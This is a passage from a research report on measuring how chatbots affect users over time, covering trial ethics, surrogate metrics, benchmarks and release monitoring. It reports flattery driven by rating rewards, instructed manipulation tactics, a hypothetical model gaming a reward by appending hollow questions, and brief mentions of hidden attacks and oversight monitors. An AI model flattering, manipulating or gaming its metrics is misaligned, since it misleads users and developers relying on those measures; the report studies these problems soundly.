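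Comparing a trial with a general release justifies the trial only if the developer could defend giving each version to everyone. A new model that the company sincerely believes is an improvement may pass this test, but a deliberately worsened chatbot or a bot that pretends to be a trauma counsellor does not. A trial of a deliberately worsened chatbot therefore needs a separate justification, including participants' informed consent. The comparison also doesn't show that developers can ignore consent in trials, since they may owe users more information about general releases too.

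### A stopping rule for an affectionate chatbot

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a more affectionate version of its chatbot makes people dependent on it. The developer recruits 2,000 adult volunteers and randomly gives half the affectionate version and half the current one for 12 weeks. Before the trial starts, it decides what to monitor, who will see the data and what will end someone's participation.

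| What the trial monitors | Who sees it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Messages suggesting suicide or a loss of touch with reality | A classifier reads every message, and a clinician on call sees those it flags | The clinician contacts the person that day and ends their use of the assigned version if the danger is real |
| A weekly depression and anxiety score from 0 to 12 | A clinician who does not know which version the person has | A rise of 4 points since the start leads to a call, and a second week at that level ends use of the assigned version |
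| Failed attempts to cut down, from a weekly question | The study coordinator | The first report leads to an offer of help, and a second in a row ends use of the assigned version |
| Requests to leave | The study coordinator | Participation ends at once, and the person keeps what they have earned |
| Harm in each arm after 4 and 8 weeks | An independent board with no members from the company | The board stops the whole trial if the gap between the arms passes a limit set in advance |

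The board needs an exact limit. Suppose that by week 4, 50 of the 1,000 people with the current version have had a 4-point rise in their depression and anxiety score. The board could stop the trial if at least 76 of the 1,000 people with the affectionate version have had the same rise. If the two versions were equally safe, chance would produce a gap this large against the affectionate version less than 1% of the time.

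If the affectionate version doubled the rate from 5% to 10%, this first check would stop the trial about 97% of the time. If it raised the rate only to 7%, the check would do so about a third of the time. A limit that was easier to trigger would catch smaller harms but also stop more trials of harmless models. Very serious events need a different rule. If a clinician thinks the chatbot may have contributed to even one suicide attempt, the board should pause the trial and review the case without waiting for a statistical difference.

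People who stop using their assigned version should still receive the surveys, provided they agree, so that the results include those it harmed most.

Ending participation can itself cause distress. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants felt sadder about parting from the warmer models. The developer should tell people the end date at the start, remind them two weeks before, let them keep copies of their conversations and check on them a month later. If the clinician has to end someone's use early, that person should get human support straight away.

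### Minors and people in crisis

An experiment in a live product may include children without the developer knowing. In February 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined Reddit £14.5 million. According to the ICO's *Reddit, Inc* (2026), the company had no robust way to check ages and therefore no lawful basis for processing the personal information of children under 13. It had also failed to assess the risks to children before January 2025. A developer without a robust age check can't honestly promise that an experiment includes only adults.

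Keeping minors out of trials leaves a gap in the evidence. Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70% of US teenagers use AI companions. Researchers could limit trials with teenagers to changes that should make a product safer, such as less affectionate replies, and ask both the teenager and a parent for consent. Teenagers may confide in the chatbot about their parents, so researchers should promise them that their parents will not see the conversations. Researchers should also tell the family beforehand what kinds of danger would make them break that promise.

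People in crisis may be the most likely to suffer harm, so excluding them can make a model look safer than it is. But giving them a version that may add to their risk is hard to defend, so researchers should give them only versions meant to be safer, under a clinician's care. During a long trial, someone who was well at the start may also become manic and unable to judge whether to continue. Researchers should ask for consent again every few weeks and let participants name a relative or doctor to contact.

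### Blinding and payment

In a blinded trial, participants do not know which version they have, because knowing could affect their answers. Researchers can do this without lying by telling participants that the versions differ in conversational style, that chance will decide who gets which, and that everyone will find out at the end which one they had. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who study misinformation, accept that researchers sometimes have to disguise a study's exact purpose, according to Swissinfo. For example, they might describe a study of fake news as one about news consumption. But people still have to know that they are taking part in research and agree to the use of their data.

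Researchers should not hide a risk that could affect someone's decision to join. Warning participants that some versions may make people more attached to the AI could put them on their guard and weaken the effect. Because every arm gets the same warning, the comparison is still fair, though it may understate the effect on unwarned users. After the trial, researchers should explain anything they withheld and let people withdraw their data.

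Payment can make it harder for participants to leave a study. Kirk and colleagues paid bonuses for completing weeks, so a participant who felt worse in the third week would have had to choose between stopping and earning the money. Paying participants for completing surveys instead of for using the chatbot avoids this conflict.

### Linking conversations to surveys

To study slow harms, researchers may want to link months of private chatbot conversations to survey answers. Suppose a woman agrees to this in March for a study of wellbeing, and in June asks the chatbot how to leave her husband. She probably did not have such a conversation in mind when she agreed, and her husband has not agreed to researchers using information about him.

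Removing names would give participants only limited protection, because their conversations may contain enough detail to identify them. The Zurich researchers tried to infer personal traits from Reddit posts alone, which often contain far less personal detail than private conversations. The canton's data protection commissioner was concerned that this profiling might have broken the law.

Researchers should ask separately for permission to use survey answers, records of when people use the chatbot, automatic labels for their conversations, and the text of those conversations. Many studies need only a label, such as "asked for emotional support". The developer can add the labels and then delete the study's copy of the text. A separate team can hold the key that connects survey answers to accounts. A monthly reminder should let participants pause the collection or exclude particular conversations.

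Privacy can conflict with safety, because researchers can't promise that nobody will read a participant's messages and also have a clinician respond to signs of suicide risk. Researchers have to state in the consent form who may read which messages and whether anyone is watching for emergencies. Otherwise, a participant who writes that she is in danger might wrongly assume that someone will respond.

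Some people will refuse to share their chat records, and this can bias the results because people with the most sensitive conversations may be the most likely to refuse. Only about half the participants in Zhao and colleagues' abstention trial shared their ChatGPT records. Researchers should let people who refuse take part in the surveys anyway and compare their answers with everyone else's.

Even public writing can be sensitive. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* reports that researchers who had stated that they had ethical approval retracted a paper after complaints, including some from people with experience of what it described. People who share private conversations for one study have a stronger claim than people who post publicly to decide how researchers use their words. A developer should ask them again before using those conversations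 for anything else, including training its next model.

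## Using quick measurements to predict slow outcomes

A developer may train dozens of versions of a model before a release and have only days to choose among them. Dependence or a lost skill can take months to appear in users, and a long trial of every version would cost too much. Developers therefore need quick surrogate measures to predict these outcomes, as cancer researchers use tumour size to predict survival.

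| Quick measurement | Time it takes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Grading conversations | Hours | What people do with the replies |
| Simulated users, played by a language model | Hours | How real people react |
| Ratings straight after a conversation | Days | Consequences the user has not met yet |
| Ratings after people have acted on the advice | Days to weeks | Mistakes the user never discovers |

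### Grading conversations

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a count of manipulative tactics predicts how much a model influences people. In nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, people either read information cards or talked to Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, investments or food supplements. One version of the model had instructions to persuade people using tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt, while another had the same goal but no instructions to use those tactics.

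In the policy conversations, an AI grader found at least one tactic in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their beliefs, agreed to sign a petition or offered to donate money. A developer relying on the grader would have expected a large difference.

Counting manipulative tactics can still be useful. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as harmful in itself because it bypasses a person's reasoning, so a developer may want to remove the tactics whatever their effect. The version of the model told to use them also changed some beliefs more often in the conversations about investments and supplements. The researchers graded only the policy conversations for these tactics, so it's unclear whether the count would have predicted those differences.

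How people talk to an assistant can also predict better results with its help but worse results later. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) asked 111 people to finish a game of Othello with help from GPT-5.5, which had access to the best move, and then two similar games alone. People who more often asked for the move did better with help (a correlation of 0.375) but worse alone (−0.22). People who more often explained their own thinking did no better with help but did better alone (0.36). A developer who judged the assistant by players' results with help would have encouraged them to ask for moves, even though this predicted worse play alone. However, the players chose how to talk, so the study doesn't establish that getting people to explain their thinking would improve their play.

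### Simulated users

Simulated users let a developer test thousands of long conversations overnight, but they are easier to deal with than real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the user on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, showed little realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback. AI agents also succeeded more often with them than with people.

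Results also depend on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user changed the same agent's success rate by nearly 9 percentage points. That could easily exceed the difference between two models a developer wants to compare. Simulation can also exaggerate a problem. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in synthetic conversations than in real ones.

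Simulators do better in some narrow settings. *MirrorBench* (2026) describes a study in which simulated users ranked assistants much as people did on mathematics tutoring and document writing. But those rankings were about the quality of the help. A simulated student has no real skill that could decline over three months. If a developer asks the simulator to fill in a loneliness scale, its answer is another prediction that the developer has to check against real people.

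### Ratings before and after acting on advice

Immediate ratings come from real people, but people often give them before they know whether the advice was good. These ratings can also favour a model whose appeal soon fades, as with the relationship-seeking models that Kirk and colleagues tested. In the Othello study, people who had used the AI later rated their own unaided play higher than people who had never had it rated theirs, although their results were not significantly better.

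In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people installed a browser extension for two weeks. It asked them to rate a chatbot's advice straight away, and again when they opened an email on a similar subject, such as a hotel booking after a conversation about travel. The extension recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 had both ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

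People lowered their trust rating for the advice in 32 of the 40 cases where they changed it. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed, which her immediate rating could not have reflected.

The statistical evidence is weak. The fall in trust had a p-value of 0.045, which would not be significant after correcting for the five qualities people rated. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, yet the p-value was 0.068. The test gives that value if only four people changed their ratings and all moved the same way. An email on the same subject doesn't prove that someone acted on the advice. Being asked to reconsider may also make people more critical.

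Delayed ratings seem worth collecting on a larger scale because they can reveal bad advice when users notice its results. They probably won't reveal false beliefs that nobody corrects, since users often favourably rate the conversations that led to those beliefs.

### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe how to combine several quick signals into one prediction. Researchers start with people they have followed long enough to measure both the signals and the slow outcome, and learn a formula that predicts the outcome from the signals. They then run a short trial of the new treatment, measure only the signals, and apply the formula to each participant. The difference between the arms' average predictions is the estimated effect on the outcome. With two signals and a linear formula,

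predicted effect = b₁ × effect on signal 1 + b₂ × effect on signal 2

where b₁ and b₂ are the weights in the formula. Suppose the signals are how often users hand over decisions, with a weight of 0.3, and how often they use the chatbot late at night, with a weight of 0.1. If a new model raises the first by 0.2 standard deviations and lowers the second by 0.1, the predicted effect on dependence is 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.05 standard deviations.

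The prediction is correct on average under three conditions:

- Chance decided who got which model in the short trial.
- The model affects the outcome only through the measured signals. Among people with the same signals and the same starting characteristics, knowing which model they used would not help predict the outcome.
- The signals predict the outcome in the same way in both groups of people.

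Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They learned the formula from people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, then used it to predict the programme's effect in Riverside. With the first 18 months of data, the prediction came close to the measured effect on employment over nine years. Its standard error was 35% smaller than the direct measurement's, because the prediction left out later changes in employment that were unrelated to the programme.

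Slow outcomes are harder to predict for chatbots than for a training course that ends, because people go on using a chatbot and it can keep affecting them in ways the early signals did not capture. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, lists this as an open problem for any permanent change to a service.

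The formula can also be wrong even when the signals capture everything the model does. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that something unmeasured may influence both the signals and the outcome. For example, lonely people may ask a chatbot for more reassurance and stay lonely for other reasons. The formula would then count that loneliness as an effect of the reassurance.

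### A good signal that ranks two models wrongly

Suppose a developer wants to predict how dependent managers will be on a chatbot after three months. As a quick signal, it uses a grader's score from 0 to 10 for how much a user hands decisions over to the chatbot within a conversation. Among past users, the signal had a correlation of 0.6 with later dependence, and the average dependence score at each signal value was 20 + 4 × signal.

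The developer now compares models A and B. Model B asks managers for their own view before it answers, so they hand over fewer decisions in each conversation. But it also remembers earlier conversations, so managers like Daniel stop keeping track of their staff. They can ask the chatbot who requested leave and why they, as managers, refused it. Memory adds 10 points to every manager's dependence without changing the score of any single conversation.

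| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average signal | 5 | 4 |
| Predicted dependence | 40 | 36 |
| Added by memory | 0 | 10 |
| Actual dependence | 40 | 46 |

The developer would choose B, expecting dependence to be 4 points lower, and it would turn out 6 points higher. Checking the signal again among B's users would not reveal the mistake. The correlation between handing over decisions and dependence would still be 0.6, because adding 10 points to everyone's dependence score doesn't change it.

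A randomized comparison of the two models after three months would reveal it. The developer could then add a signal for memory, such as how often managers ask the chatbot for facts about their own team. A grader would have to read each person's conversations over several weeks to measure this.

### Validating a signal

A signal therefore has to predict differences between models, and correlations between users can't establish that it does. A developer could validate one as follows:

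1. Choose the slow outcome, the quick signal and the largest acceptable prediction error.
2. Collect past trials that randomly assigned people to different models and measured both the signal and the outcome.
3. Calculate each trial's effect on the signal and on the outcome, and learn how the two kinds of effect are related.
4. Leave out one trial, learn the relation from the others and predict the missing result. Repeat this for every trial.
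5. Predict the effect of a new model, record the prediction, and run a long trial to check it.

Suppose that, in past trials, models raised dependence by 0.03 standard deviations for every 0.1 they raised the signal. A new model raises the signal by 0.2, so the developer predicts that it will raise dependence by 0.06. If the long trial gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.09, the result is consistent with the prediction. If the interval runs from 0.12 to 0.18, the model is probably affecting people in some way that the signal doesn't capture.

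Chance can create a false correlation in the third step. If one arm happens to contain more lonely people, they may raise both its signal and its later dependence. Over many trials, the differences between arms in signal and in dependence will then be correlated even if no model had any effect. Sigerson and colleagues describe how to correct for this by randomly splitting each trial's participants, then measuring the effect on the signal in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other.

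The larger obstacle is a shortage of trials. According to Sigerson and colleagues, learning a formula from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the formula has signals, and few platforms have enough. AI developers are probably worse off. The three large trials that assigned people to different model behaviour for several weeks varied different things and measured mostly different outcomes, so their results can't be combined to learn one formula.

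### Evidence from online platforms

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, used the first 14 days of 200 A/B tests at Netflix to predict results over 63 days. The predictions and the actual results gave the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Some agreement was to be expected, because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. About 79% of the 63-day results were also not significant, so always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right that often.

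The quick measure identified 65% of the changes that proved significantly beneficial and never favoured one that proved significantly harmful. An AI developer that missed a third of harmful changes would have a more serious problem than a streaming service that misses a third of beneficial ones and so forgoes some improvements.

The short-term and long-term effects of a change sometimes go in opposite directions. Facebook removed some quality controls, including those against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. Experts at the workshop thought such reversals were rare overall but more common when a change affects the quality of content. Changing how much a chatbot flatters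 people seems more like those cases than like adding a new menu, so developers should be wary of early results.

The experts also warned that a signal usually works only for the kind of change researchers validated it on. A formula learned from experiments on notifications can give wrong predictions in experiments on ranking. A signal that predicts the effects of a warmer tone may not predict the effects of adding memory.

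### ImpactBench

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* is designed to grade models for their effects on people. Each of its 809 metrics describes a good behaviour the model should show or a bad one it should avoid. For each metric, one language model plays a teenager or an adult in conversations of up to six turns and tries to provoke a failure, and another judges the result. The team tested ten models in 48,540 conversations. The models showed the good behaviours in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the bad ones in 53.1%.

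The models did worst on learning, where they avoided the bad behaviours only 16.3% of the time. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline pressed Claude Sonnet 5 until it wrote a whole essay, which it described as "ready to paste in". Bastani and colleagues found that students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot scored lower when they worked without help, which supports treating this behaviour as a risk.

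After a two-day workshop, the team invited researchers and practitioners to propose behaviours for the benchmark to measure, with evidence that each one matters and examples for the judge. The team also adapted existing benchmarks. A language model drafted the metrics, and experts within the team revised, merged or removed them.

Nineteen outside experts then reviewed conversations for 18 of the metrics. They judged the examples an adequate test in 20 of 33 assessments, were unsure about 10 and rejected 3. The AI judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases. Individual experts agreed with each other less often, between 44% and 73% of the time depending on the metric. They agreed least on whether a reply supported learning, and an AI judge can't settle what counts as good teaching if teachers and psychologists disagree about it.

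None of these checks involved following real users. The team states that the benchmark measures "behavioral proxies" and that passing a test of support for independence does not show that users become more independent. The team also tested models without memory and other features of finished products, so the benchmark would miss the effect in the managers' example. The failure rates also don't describe ordinary use, because reviewers judged that the simulated user applied significant or extreme pressure in 71% of the conversations they sampled.

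### Training on the signal

Once developers have a score, they will want to improve it. The ImpactBench team suggests feeding failures back into training, and Mitchell and colleagues propose doing the same with measures of how people change. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that scores computed from users' text are weak substitutes for validated questionnaires unless researchers check them properly.

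Training a model on a quick measurement can make it stop predicting the slow outcome. Suppose that in past trials, users became better at working alone when the model asked for their view, because it also waited for their answer. If the developer then rewards asking, the model may learn to add "What do you think?" to replies that already contain the full solution. The share of replies with such a question might rise from 20% to 90%, and a formula based on the past trials would predict a large gain in skill, even though users learn no more than before.

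Sigerson and colleagues give a similar example from online platforms. If use after seven days predicts use after sixty days, a company can raise seven-day use by sending everyone a notification every seven days, without making the product more worth returning to. OpenAI's reward for thumbs-up ratings probably contributed to the flattering version of GPT-4o in a similar way.

Even choosing the version with the best score from many causes a mild form of the problem. Suppose 20 versions affect users equally, and the predicted effect of each is wrong by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. The version with the best score will seem about 0.09 better than the average one by luck.

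A developer can keep some metrics out of training and use them only for testing. If the trained metrics improve and the others do not, the model has probably learned to exploit the trained ones. But all the metrics may miss the same thing, such as memory, so the developer also has to test the trained model on people and re-estimate how the metrics relate to later outcomes.

### How far benchmarks can replace studies of people

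Benchmarks are enough for measuring behaviour that is wrong regardless of its consequences, such as encouraging a teenager to keep secrets from her parents. They can also help a developer decide which versions to trial and what the trial should measure. But they are not yet a sound basis for claiming that one model leaves people less dependent or more skilled than another. In the best direct test of this, Akbulut and colleagues found that a large difference in graded behaviour did not reliably predict a difference in outcomes.

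Validating a benchmark across many models would be expensive. A study that randomly assigned people to the ten models ImpactBench scored would need about 15,700 participants to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two models. It would still provide only ten data points, one per model, for comparing scores with outcomes. If the true correlation were 0.6, the study would find a significant correlation less than half the time.

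A better start would be to give one model two sets of instructions that produce very different scores on the learning metrics, and randomly assign students to the two versions for a term. If both groups then did equally well without AI, and the confidence interval for the difference between them was narrow, the developer would have little reason to choose between models based on much smaller differences in those scores.

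## Making this evidence a routine part of releasing models

A trial that follows people for three months can outlast the model it tests. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that pace, about one every 16 days, it would release five more models during a 12-week trial. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) describes a slower pace earlier in the year, at which Google would still have released two new models during a trial of that length.

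Successive models often differ little in ability. Artificial Analysis scored Gemini 4 Neon, the last of the four, only one point above the model before it. But a similar score doesn't show that the new model treats its users the same way.

Developers are unlikely to hold back every model for three months to find out how it affects what users later do. They could instead keep trials and surveys running all year and use the latest results to judge each release.

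### Behaviours that outlast a version

Developers replace models every few weeks but face the same choices each time about how a model should treat people, such as how readily it should affirm them. A long trial can test one of these behaviours at several strengths. When a new model arrives, graders measure how much of the behaviour it shows, and researchers estimate the likely effect from the old trial. Kirk and colleagues made this possible for relationship-seeking by placing commercial models on the same scale as the model versions in their trial.

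Suppose the trial found that each extra point out of 10 a model scored for affirming users raised their dependence by 0.02 standard deviations. If the next model scores 1.5 points higher than the current one, the developer can predict within a day that dependence will rise by 0.03 standard deviations. Like any surrogate measure, the score needs regular checks against real outcomes.

### When an old result stops applying

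Some changes should make a developer stop relying on an earlier trial at once:

- The new model's score lies outside the range the trial tested. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment peaked at a moderate dose, so researchers can't assume that a trend continues in a straight line.
- The product gains a feature that lets the behaviour affect people in a new way. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", which it describes in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) as always-on agents. Trials of ten-minute chats are a poor guide to an assistant that never stops working.
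- Different people start using the product, for example because a school system buys it for its pupils.
- Newer measurements contradict the prediction.

Results also lose value gradually. Suppose a trial estimated that a behaviour raises dependence by 0.02 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.03, and the developer wants to rule out an effect of 0.10. Each later release may have changed the effect a little. If those changes are random and independent, with a standard deviation of τ per release, then after k releases

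standard error = √(0.03² + kτ²)

The old trial still rules out 0.10 as long as 0.02 plus 1.96 of these standard errors is less than 0.10. That holds for seven releases if τ = 0.01, but for only one if τ = 0.02. A developer can estimate τ only by repeating the same trial on several successive models, which is a good reason to standardize the trial early.

### Panels, holdouts and limits

A workable routine could have five parts:

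1. At the start of the year, the developer publishes the outcomes it will measure, the largest effects it will accept, and the name of a person who can delay or reverse a release.
2. Before each release, graders score the new model on the behaviours that past trials have tested, and researchers predict its effect on users.
3. If the prediction is close to a limit, or no past trial applies, the developer first releases the model to a random tenth of its users and surveys a sample of them.
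4. Each month, new volunteers join a standing panel and agree to regular surveys. Chance decides whether each one receives every update or joins a holdout on an older version.
5. If the panel's results pass a limit, the named person decides within a week what to change, and publishes the reasons.

The panel needs new entrants because people who have answered the same questions ten times may answer from habit, and those who stay are probably more contented than those who leave. New entrants also include people who have only just started using AI. The random assignment within each month's entrants separates the model's effects from the season's. Comparing September's entrants with January's would mix the two.

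Anthropic already has something close to a panel. The privacy terms for its AI interviewer allow the company to analyse one person's answers across several studies, and to combine answers with aggregated summaries of how people use Claude. Anthropic would still need regular surveys and random assignment to estimate a model's effects.

The named person should not be someone whose pay depends on how much people use the product. When OpenAI's testers had doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update, the company weighed those doubts against favourable A/B results and released it. Limits set months earlier make it harder to reason this way just before a launch.

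OpenAI has since begun using some tests this way for other risks. For GPT-6 Astra, it introduced alignment evaluations that can block a model even from internal use, and monitoring that alerts staff who can stop the model's work. A developer could use evidence about what users later do in the same way.

Going back to an old model can also do harm. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of one set of attacks hidden in material the model reads, while its predecessor resisted 96.23%. Users moved back to the predecessor would lose that added protection. Where possible, the developer should remove the harmful behaviour and keep the rest of the new model.

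### A twelve-month calendar

Suppose a developer recruits 500 volunteers a month, each for a six-month term, and randomly assigns half of them to the holdout. Holdout members who join between January and June stay on the January version, and those who join later stay on the July version. If 5% of volunteers drop out each month, the panel levels off at about 2,650 people.

| Month | Main work | People taking part |
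|---|---|---|
| January | Publish outcomes and limits, freeze the January version, start the panel | 500 join, and 500 more every month |
| April | Start a three-month trial of one behaviour, such as asking for the user's view first | 1,870 volunteers from outside the panel |
| May | Audit whether people catch planted errors | 320 panel members |
| June | Compare the two arms after three months of use | About 1,290 who joined by March |
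| July | Freeze the July version, finish the behaviour trial and update the predictions | The April volunteers |
| August | Test skills without AI | About 400 panel members |
| October | Repeat the planted-error audit | 320 panel members |
| December | Compare the arms after six months of use, and publish every result | About 2,200 who joined by June |

The programme would need about six staff: two researchers, two engineers, a panel coordinator and a clinician. At $12,000 a month each, they would cost $864,000 over 12 months. Payments of $10 per survey and $50 per test would add about $547,000, for a total of roughly $1.4 million, plus recruitment fees and computing.

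If people's scores before and after correlate at 0.7, the June comparison could reliably detect an effect of about 0.11 standard deviations, and the December one about 0.09. The December comparison would have a standard error of about 0.03. Suppose the developer's limit for dependence is 0.05. If it acts only when the whole 95% interval is above 0.05, it will respond to a true rise of 0.08 only about one time in six. If it acts whenever the estimate exceeds 0.05, it will respond to such a rise about 84% of the time, and to updates with no effect about 5% of the time. The second rule seems better when the response takes little effort, such as changing an instruction to the model.

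Any update since January could have caused an alarm in December, so the developer would still have to find out which one was responsible. The developer could look for a likely cause in the graders' scores. If the affirmation score jumped in May, for example, the next behaviour trial should test affirmation.

A small company probably can't afford all this. Several developers could pay an independent organization to run one panel across their products. The organization could then also follow people who switch from one product to another.

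### What developers test now

Developers publicly report their safety tests mainly in system cards, which they publish with new models. OpenAI has tested for unhealthy attachment since October 2025, when its *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* introduced test sets for emotional reliance and mental health. *AI craziness mitigation efforts* quotes the company's commitment to add emotional reliance to its standard safety testing for future models. These are output-level evaluations, since an AI grader checks whether the model's replies comply with OpenAI's policies.

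OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, goes a little further by using simulated users who adapt to the model's replies. In conversations OpenAI designed to be difficult, the share of replies about self-harm that broke its policies rose from 3.3% with the previous default model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. For emotional reliance, the share rose from 1.1% to 3.9%, but OpenAI treats the two models' performance as comparable because the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI also reports that it saw no increase in undesirable responses on these subjects during "online experimentation", and says it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

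Even the live experiment, as OpenAI reports it, measured the model's responses. The company could have gathered some evidence on dependence itself by surveying a sample of the people in the experiment and asking, for instance, whether they had tried to cut down their use.

Anthropic's published results are similar. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as its predecessor in tests of mental health conversations. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says its standard safety evaluations, including those on user wellbeing, assess how the model handles requests.

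Developers study people before a release when they are worried about misuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of biology and rare-earth exercises with Claude Mythos 5.2. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. A study of that length could also test whether users catch planted errors, but it would be far too short to measure dependence.

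Google's researchers have run large studies of people, including the manipulation experiments by Akbulut and colleagues and the tutoring trial in Sierra Leone. But Denton and colleagues, at Google Research and Google DeepMind, observe that evidence on long-term effects usually arrives after a model's development and rarely influences its training or evaluation. They add that panels are hard to scale, and that outcomes are hard to trace to one model behaviour because so much else is happening in people's lives. Random assignment helps with tracing outcomes, but the difficulty of scaling is a reason to keep the panel small and use quick checks for most releases.

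Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took part in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, and Mowshowitz lists the institute's own tests among the alignment results for Mythos 5.2. If developers gave the institute access to an old and a new version of a model for several months, it could follow users of both.

### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot, run between February and August 2026, in which the company let three outside groups design studies. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied how people divide work with AI, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab studied how they feel while using it, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time coding agents save. Each study covered about 250,000 Claude conversations from April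 and May.

The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and software grouped the answers into categories. The researchers saw only the categories and their sizes, never the conversations. The Stanford team found that over half of the conversations involved delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three quarters, people set the direction and Claude assisted. That is encouraging for accountability, but it can't show whether anyone checked the result after closing the chat.

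Anthropic could review the studies only for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy, and details that might help people break its rules. The groups were otherwise free to publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that the company altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the categories it reviewed, mostly because they described ways around its safeguards. The company also dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading answers.

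These terms are generous, but Anthropic still chose the partners, all of whom it already knew. It also paid for the analysis and had the final say on which data to share. This resembles the "independence by permission" that Wagner criticized in Meta's election research. A regulator or a research council could choose the partners instead.

Anthropic tested the privacy protections by giving specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users. They identified nobody, although they linked one category to a popular open-source project.

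The method has other weaknesses. When asked what Claude did wrong, Claude will find a fault even in a good conversation, so Anthropic advises against using the open-ended categories to estimate how common a harm is. In Anthropic's earlier test of the tool, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their category, but that test covered only their subjects, not users' emotions or the model's behaviour. The pilot also left out business accounts, so it would miss a manager like Daniel if his employer paid for the chatbot.

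The main limitation for studying downstream outcomes is that nobody can follow a user over time. Each study drew a separate random sample, and Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its privacy analysis if it supported longitudinal research. A limited version seems possible, in which the developer links surveys to assigned model versions on its own servers, runs code written by outside researchers, and releases only the average for each arm. An average over a thousand people reveals very little about any one of them. The researchers would have to avoid small subgroups, since someone who knows the total can sometimes work out a missing figure by subtraction.

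Anthropic found that protecting users' privacy and the researchers' independence made the pilot slow and demanding to run, and the company has not decided how far to expand it. Its staff reviewed every category before sharing the data. A panel that reported the same figures every month might need less review than a series of unrelated studies.

### Reasons not to look

A developer can lose money by acting on this evidence. Suppose a version of a model that asks people to think first makes them less dependent on it, and 2% of 20 million subscribers cancel as a result. At $20 a month each, the developer loses $8 million a month, and the benefit goes to its users. The incentive to ignore the evidence is weaker for products that schools and employers buy, because these buyers may pay more for an assistant that leaves people able to work without it.

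Records of harm can also end up in court. Internal Meta research on how Instagram affected teenage girls, which former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021, later appeared in lawsuits by US states. A company that never measures a harm can say it didn't know, but that defence weakens as outside researchers publish more trials. A record of finding a problem and fixing it quickly should help a company. Still, lawyers may reasonably advise against a study if nobody has promised to act on its results.

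Developers that do run these studies may publish only the favourable ones. Suppose a company runs ten studies of a model that raises dependence by 0.05 standard deviations, and each study has a standard error of 0.05. If it publishes the three most favourable, their average will be about zero, and readers will see three properly conducted studies that found no harm. If the company registers every study beforehand, with a date by which the results will appear, outsiders can see that seven are missing.

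### Monitoring drugs after approval

Drug companies face similar incentives, but regulators can require them to keep studying a drug after approving it. Regulators also collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients. These reports work well for unusual events that soon follow a dose, but badly for problems that are also common among people who don't take the drug. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial with about 2,600 people found that those taking it had nearly twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as those taking a placebo. The difference became clear only after 18 months. Heart attacks are so common in older people that individual reports could hardly have established that Vioxx increased the risk. Loneliness is even more common, so a "report a problem" button won't show whether a chatbot causes it.

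Unlike a drug's formula, however, a chatbot keeps changing, so flu vaccines are a closer comparison. Manufacturers update them most years to match the virus, and regulators generally don't require a new trial to show that each update prevents illness. They rely on how earlier vaccines performed and on quicker checks, and public health agencies then estimate how well the vaccine worked that season. AI developers could treat small updates the same way and save long trials for new features such as memory or a companion voice.

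### What the law requires

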